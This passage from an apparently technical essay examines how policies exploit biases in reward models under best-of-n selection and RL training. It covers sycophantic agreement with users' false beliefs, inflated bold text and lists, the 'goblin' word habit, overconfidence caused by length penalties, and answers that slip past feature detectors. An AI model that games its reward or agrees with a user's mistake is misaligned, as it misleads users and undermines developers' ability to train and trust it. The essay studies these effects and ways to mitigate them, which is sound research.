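Some features are themselves harmful, so how often they appear is informative about quality. Shapira and colleagues studied one such feature, agreement with a user's false belief. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the mistake. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

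On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. The researchers then grouped the prompts by which type of answer scored higher on average and ran best-of-n with a different policy, which was not instructed to agree or to correct. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others.

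This result was not guaranteed, because the tilt compares average scores, while best-of-n selection depends on the highest ones. But the test is modest, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It mainly shows that the tilt carried over from instructed answers to ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the style of the answers, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore come from an encouraging tone.

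The experiment reports how often the selected answers agreed with the user, but not how much agreement added to their scores, so it doesn't give a bias share. It also doesn't show that selection makes a policy more agreeable overall, since the tilt favoured correction on most prompts. A public model that other developers trained with PPO did agree with users more often than its starting policy. But Shapira and colleagues did not control its training, so they can't attribute the increase to the tilt they measured.

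### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from the preference data to the trained policy. They first removed every answer with lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model preferred the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected without bias. They then added pairs in which the list version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Doubling the number of added pairs raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, making 0.7% of the data biased pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

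These figures show how few examples it takes to give a judge a consistent preference, but not how large that preference is in score points.

With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, best-of-n increased the fraction of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the fraction with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model without the added pairs also made both formats more common, perhaps because it still had some preference for bold text or because the better answers happened to contain more formatting.

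Training had a larger effect, though the starting policy was different and used much less formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting policy answered all 60,000 prompts in a single round, and training used the best and worst answer to each. In iterative DPO, they divided the prompts into three rounds, and in each round the latest policy wrote the answers and served as the reference. The table compares the resulting policies, including their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

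| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27% | 10% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 45% | 21% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% | 29% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 27% | 56% | 33% | 80.5% | 62.8% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of judge scores, so the iterative policy's extra formatting did not come from extra feedback. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy already used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000. The later increase came from scoring new answers written by a policy that had already changed, as the argument about repeated sampling predicts.

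Odds show the difference better than percentages do. If a yes-or-no feature is independent of quality, ideal training multiplies its odds by exp(λb). Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by 12, and iterative DPO by about 100. Both used the same judge, so b is the same, and iterative DPO's increase corresponds to a λ almost twice as large. For lists, the same calculation gives a λ about 1.5 times as large. Neither method follows the ideal policy exactly, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much further new answers allow training to go.

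The win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, but how much of that gain came from formatting is unknown. AlpacaEval's judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which strongly preferred bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, and the benchmark corrects scores only for length. Accuracy in mathematics and programming changed by less than four percentage points under every method. Those tests don't reward formatting, but they also don't measure the quality of explanations or advice, so the real improvement could be large or small. Splitting the gain by amount of formatting, as Singhal and colleagues did by length, would have reduced this uncertainty.

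### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account from a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked how often it used certain words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

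OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But one reward used in training also favoured the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them.

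The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. This is good evidence that a policy can carry a rewarded habit over to prompts where it isn't rewarded. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reusing a model's outputs in this way can pass a habit on to a later model that never received the original reward. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

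The bonus could have been tiny. Under ideal training, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common (a 175% rise) when λb is about 1, so at λ = 100 a bonus of 0.01 points would be enough. But OpenAI doesn't report the size of the bonus, and the 76.2% figure gives only its direction in each dataset. OpenAI also doesn't report how common the words were originally, so readers can't convert the 175% rise into a number of answers.

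The account therefore isn't enough to establish a bias share, and it includes no measure of whether the answers became better or worse. The line between quality and bias is also unclear, since the reward was supposed to encourage playful language and a single goblin metaphor is playful. The problem was repetition across millions of conversations, which a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect. OpenAI says the habit crept in without the collapse in test results or spike in a training metric that usually points to a fault. That would be consistent with a bonus that supplied very little of the gain in score, even as the word "goblin" became easy to notice.

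## What moves the crossover?

A developer with a biased judge can change the bias weight, the feature's spread, the differences in quality between answers, or the optimisation strength. The table shows how several of these changes affect the pass/fail prompt from earlier sections, where half of the starting answers pass, b is 0.1 and the feature has a standard deviation of one. The crossovers are for ideal KL-penalised training.

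| Change | Marginal crossover (λ) | Cumulative crossover (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 50 |
| Halve b or σ_F | 6.0 | 200 |
| Use a harder prompt (10% pass at the start) | 6.8 | 90 |
| Average four judges with the same bias | 4.6 | 50 |
| Average four judges, each biased toward a different feature | 6.0 | 200 |
| Strengthen the KL penalty | 4.6 | 50 |
| Hide the feature from the judge | never | never |

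### Editing the judge

A reward model's output layer usually takes the list of numbers, h, that the network has computed from the prompt and answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only those final weights, w. They estimate the direction C in which h moves as an attribute such as length increases, then subtract some of the part of w that lies along C:

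new w = w − s × (w·C / C·C) × C.

At s = 1, the score no longer covaries with the measured attribute in the data used to estimate C. The method includes edits for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). For each attribute, it uses the s that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and applies up to four edits. This requires no data on which answers people preferred.

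A judge whose score has zero covariance with the feature can still have a nonzero bias weight. Under the additive model, the covariance is bσ_F² + ρσ_Qσ_F, where b is the bias weight and ρ is the correlation between quality and the feature. If the edit changes only b, the covariance reaches zero at b = −ρσ_Q/σ_F. With equal spreads and ρ = 0.3, the edited judge would subtract 0.3 points per unit of the feature, where it used to add 0.1. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this overcorrection, but only for answers that resemble the held-out pairs.

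Liu and colleagues tested the edits on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, which chose among answers from two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the chosen answers from 1 to 10. The edited judge in the table combines several edits.

| Policy and judge | Quality, n = 16 | Quality, n = 64 | Quality, n = 256 | Words, n = 16 | Words, n = 64 | Words, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
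| Qwen, original | 4.84 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 246 | 253 | 265 |
| Qwen, edited | 4.97 | 4.85 | 4.97 | 221 | 220 | 228 |
| Llama, original | 4.16 | 4.54 | 4.43 | 263 | 263 | 267 |
| Llama, edited | 4.39 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 225 | 218 | 225 |

The edited judge chose answers that were 10–17% shorter than the original judge's and no worse. But its advantage in quality was largest at n = 16, and it would have grown with n if the length bias took over under harder selection. The original judge's choices also got only slightly longer between n = 16 and n = 256. The edit clearly lowered the weight on length, but the experiment is a weak test of whether it delayed a crossover. Liu and colleagues don't report the judge's own scores, so the bias share is unknown.

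Under GRPO training, the two judges' effects differed more clearly for one policy. With the original judge, the Qwen policy's answers grew from 274 to 331 words and their quality rose by 0.05 points, while with the edited judge they grew to 285 words and quality rose by 0.29 points. The Llama policy improved about equally with either judge. These averages come from 100 prompts and have no error bars, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference in quality.

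Some biases are harder to edit out. Fein and colleagues used a similar method, which compares contrasting answers (verbose and concise, for example) to find a direction, then removes that direction from h. It reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but was less effective against sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles, probably because no single direction captures them. Liu and colleagues did find less sycophancy after training with their edited judge, but the Qwen policy's drop from 8% to 4% was a difference of about four answers.

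### The smallest penalty that stops a feature growing

A developer can also leave the judge alone and subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that has the feature. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be for a yes-or-no feature. Let M₁ be the average of exp(λS) among the starting policy's answers with the feature, and M₀ the same average among those without it. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the feature by M₁/M₀. A penalty multiplies the weight of every answer with the feature by exp(−λ × penalty), so the odds stay where they started if

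penalty = (1/λ) × log(M₁/M₀).

If this is negative, training already makes the feature rarer and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is minimal in the sense that, of all policies in which the feature is no more common than at the start, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one training would otherwise have produced.

For a feature that is independent of quality, M₁/M₀ is exp(λb) and the penalty is simply b. Otherwise it can depend heavily on λ. If scores are normal in both groups, the formula becomes

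penalty = (difference in average score) + (λ/2) × (difference in variance),

with both differences taken as answers with the feature minus answers without it. Suppose answers that agree with a user's mistake score 0.1 points lower on average, but have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.8. No penalty is necessary at λ = 0.5. At λ = 5 the penalty has to be 0.8 points, because the highest-scoring answers are now mostly ones that agree. A penalty that a developer tuned in a short, gentle run could therefore fail in a longer one.

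The formula also holds back a feature that should become more common. That is no problem for agreement with false beliefs, the case Shapira and colleagues had in mind. But if answers with headings really are better, keeping headings at their original frequency requires a penalty larger than b and reduces quality somewhat.

Separate penalties for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper proposes one shared penalty that keeps the average frequency from rising. It does not test this penalty, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

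All of this needs a reliable detector of the feature. Suppose half of the starting answers have the feature, b is 0.1, and the detector consistently misses a fifth of those answers, perhaps because they express the feature in an unusual way. The penalty cancels the bonus for the detected answers, but the missed answers keep it. At λ = 10, 57% of answers end up with the feature, compared with 73% without a penalty. At λ = 50, the figures are 97% and 99%, so the penalty makes little difference, and nearly all the answers have the form that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation and note that agreement is often implicit and hard to tell from neutrality.

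### Stopping earlier

A KL penalty applies equally, per nat, to a shift in quality and a shift in bold text. Making it stronger lowers λ, so the policy stops earlier on the same path, before the crossover, but the crossover itself doesn't move. In the worked example with expert ratings, stopping at the marginal crossover (λ = 5) instead of the cumulative one (λ = 25) gives up 0.16 points of quality and avoids eight of the ten extra bold phrases, a trade many developers would accept.

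*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost by training on a flawed judge rather than on quality itself. The paper concludes that this loss grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The formula contains exp(λ × error), where λ rises as the penalty weakens, but the loss need not grow with λ. If the judge's error is independent of quality, the formula gives a loss of zero at every λ, because the two stay independent under ideal training. The policy still drifts toward the feature the judge favors, which adds KL divergence.

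Best-of-n came close to the best score gain theoretically possible at each KL divergence on both tasks tested, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another.

With some labels for true quality, a developer can look for the best stopping point directly. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both judge scores and true-quality scores, and ranks them by judge score from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the average quality at rank u, the best n solves

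∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The expression in the first bracket is negative for low ranks and positive for high ones. At n = 16, a further draw moves probability from answers below about the 94th percentile to answers above it, and the equation finds the n at which that stops raising quality.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. At the best λ, quality is no longer correlated with the judge's ranking among the selected answers. Paes and colleagues also show how to predict the quality that ideal training would reach at each λ, using only labelled answers from the starting policy.

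Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using an artificial judge that was right except near the top, where it ranked answers backwards. When the judge was wrong about the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. They then tested it with small judges that imitate a larger one, as Gao and colleagues did. Tuning kept quality at its peak, and when a judge's rankings always disagreed with the true reward, the algorithm correctly chose λ = 0, which ignores the judge.

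The labels must cover the answers that selection will pick. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers would include only about ten of these. It would therefore be better to concentrate the labelling on high scorers.

HedgeTune also searches for a peak in quality, which is not the same as a crossover. If the feature is harmless, quality levels off without falling, and there may be no peak. In the worked example where each bold phrase lowers quality by 0.02 points, the peak is at λ = 12.5, well past the marginal crossover at 5.1. A developer who objects to the bold text itself, apart from its effect on quality, would have to stop at a lower λ.

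### Penalising unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network, without quality labels, to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so best-of-n penalizes them by subtracting a multiple of the prediction error from each score.

Unlike a KL penalty, a deduction for unusual feature values can change how hard the feature is to shift relative to quality. Suppose the deduction is 0.05 times the squared distance of the feature from its starting average. In the pass/fail example, the feature's average can then never rise by more than one unit. The bonus can add at most 0.1 points while quality can add 0.5, so the cumulative crossover disappears. The deduction has the opposite effect if excellent answers are also unusual.

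In the paper's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions and a reward model chose among up to 512 answers.

| Accuracy at n = 512 | Judge alone | Judge minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column comes from choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the judge. On the two harder benchmarks, this beat every method that used the judge, so the penalty helped partly by outweighing a judge that made selection worse. On GSM8K, combining the judge with the penalty gained less than one percentage point over the penalty alone. Some of the improvement may also come from format. The paper's example of a wrong answer demoted by the penalty did not follow the required layout. The experiments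 support using the penalty with badly flawed judges, but they don't show how it would affect a small bonus for length or bold text.

### Hiding the feature, or matching on it

If every answer the judge sees has the same amount of a feature, b no longer affects which answer is selected. For bold text, a developer can strip the formatting before judging and restore it afterwards. Selection then increases bold text only to the extent that bold text correlates with quality.

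Stripping the formatting has two weaknesses. First, the words may still reveal it, since an answer that the policy wrote as a list still reads like a list without its bullets. Second, the judge can't reward formatting that helps the reader or penalise formatting that gets in the way, so the amount of bold text could drift in either direction during training.

A developer can't remove length in the same way, but can compare answers of similar length, though this wastes draws. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one and the judge chooses only among the quarter of the answers closest to the average length. Even if the length bonus varies as much as quality does, matching on length at n = 16 raises quality by only 1.01 points, against 1.25 without matching. At n = 64 matching is slightly better, with a gain of 1.74 against 1.66. When the bias is small, throwing away three quarters of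 the answers would lose far more quality than the bias does, so matching makes sense only if the developer cares about length itself.

### Averaging several judges

Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of m judges approaches the result of training on their common average opinion, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m. This matches training on true quality if the judges' errors cancel on average, but if the judges share a bias, the policy learns it. The paper has no experiment on averaging, but earlier researchers observed both outcomes.

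In the additive model, averaging the judges' scores also averages their bias weights. Four judges that each add 0.1 points for bold text still add 0.1 on average. If one favours bold text, another length, a third lists and a fourth a confident tone, each feature adds only 0.025 points to the average score. If the four features vary independently and by the same amount, the combined bonus has half the standard deviation of any single judge's, which delays the crossover as much as halving b does. It therefore makes sense to pick judges with different biases, although the earlier estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes suggests that such judges are hard to find.

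Averaging judges' scores can even strengthen the effect of a shared bias when training divides by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of a tied group, with bσ_F = 0.1, noise of one point cut the push towards the feature to about 10% of its noiseless strength. Averaging nine judges with independent noise cuts the noise to a third of a point and raises the push to 29%, so the policy learns the bias almost three times as fast.

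### Restoring differences in quality

The bias share also falls if quality varies more, which the developer can achieve by changing only the prompts. In the pass/fail example, replacing prompts once their pass rate exceeds 90% would keep the marginal share at or below 10%, as long as at least 10% of answers to the new prompts pass.

Skipping groups whose answers are all equally good helps more. In the earlier example with groups of eight, b = 0.1 and division by the standard deviation, it cuts the marginal share from 37% to below 7% at a pass rate of 95%, and from 77% to below 7% at 99%. This is because every remaining group contains both a pass and a failure. However, most groups are tied at these pass rates, so skipping them wastes computation.

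Yu's filtering experiments showed that the judge's total score is not enough to recognise a tie. For essays and advice, which no program can check, recognising a tie takes a second, more trusted measure of quality. Anyone who has such a measure for every answer might do better to train on it directly.

### When fixing one bias feeds another

Most of these methods target a named feature, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that this often just moves the problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting.

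As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became less useful for predicting whether it was right. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, dropped from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

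Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. The additive model shows how this works. Suppose the judge adds b_L points per unit of length and b_C per unit of confidence, the developer subtracts d per unit of length, and both features are normal, independent of quality and have a standard deviation of one. If their correlation is r, ideal training raises confidence by

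λ × [b_C + (b_L − d) × r].

Suppose both bonuses are 0.1 and r is −0.5, negative because shorter answers sound more certain. Without a length penalty, confidence rises by 0.05λ. A penalty of 0.1 cancels the length bonus and doubles the rise to 0.10λ, because that bonus was also holding confidence down. A penalty of 0.3 increases the rise to 0.20λ. If r were zero, the penalty would not affect confidence.

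This also means the new bias needn't come from the judge. Even if b_C is zero, an oversized length penalty makes answers more confident. That may have happened here, because the penalties were fixed amounts rather than estimates of the judge's length bias, and Fein and colleagues found that bias to be weak within prompts when they measured the same reward model. The 0.04 rise in confidence also can't explain the 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy, which may have a simpler cause, such as the loss of useful reasoning or detail. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do serious harm, but weaker evidence that a correctly sized penalty would.

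Other features may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people asking whether they were in the wrong, and found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, though their training runs showed no significant change in it. The evaluation of BiasReducer included ratings for unsupported confidence, but its published results cover only verbosity and sycophancy, so they can't rule out the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

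### Why an audit can miss it

Developers usually estimate a bias correction on a fixed set of audit answers and then check it on similar ones. Suppose length and confidence have equal spreads, and the judge adds 0.1 points per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of confidence. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5 in the audit answers, a regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and subtracting this effect makes the judge look neutral about length. If the correlation is −0.5 among the policy's own answers, the corrected slope there is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the corrected judge penalises length as strongly as the original seemed to reward it in the audit. Selection can also favour extreme answers that the audit barely covered, where a straight-line correction may not fit.

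The length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* had a similar problem. It almost eliminated the correlation between score and length when answers were pooled across prompts. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models still penalised length on general instructions after the correction and rewarded it on school mathematics, where the correlations were larger than before. Best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model. The editing method of Fein and colleagues did better in the same kind of test, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

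Lamparth and colleagues also prove that better audit statistics can't solve the problem. They construct four starting policies with the same judge, correction and audit data. Every audit score is therefore the same for all four, even if the audit includes perfect quality labels. The correction succeeds for the first policy. For the second it improves quality but shifts another feature, for the third it replaces one bias with another and lowers quality, and for the fourth it only lowers quality.

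The proposed remedy is to use the corrected judge for best-of-n or a short training run, preferably from at least two starting policies, and then measure the resulting answers for quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This can detect shifts only in the features the developer thought to measure.

The proof applies to audit answers that don't come from the starting policy. In principle, a large enough labelled sample of the starting policy's own answers would be enough to predict the ideal policy at any λ, but the size needed is a problem. Once a policy has moved ten nats, its typical answer is roughly 22,000 times likelier than it was at the start, so a thousand of the starting policy's answers would probably include nothing like it.
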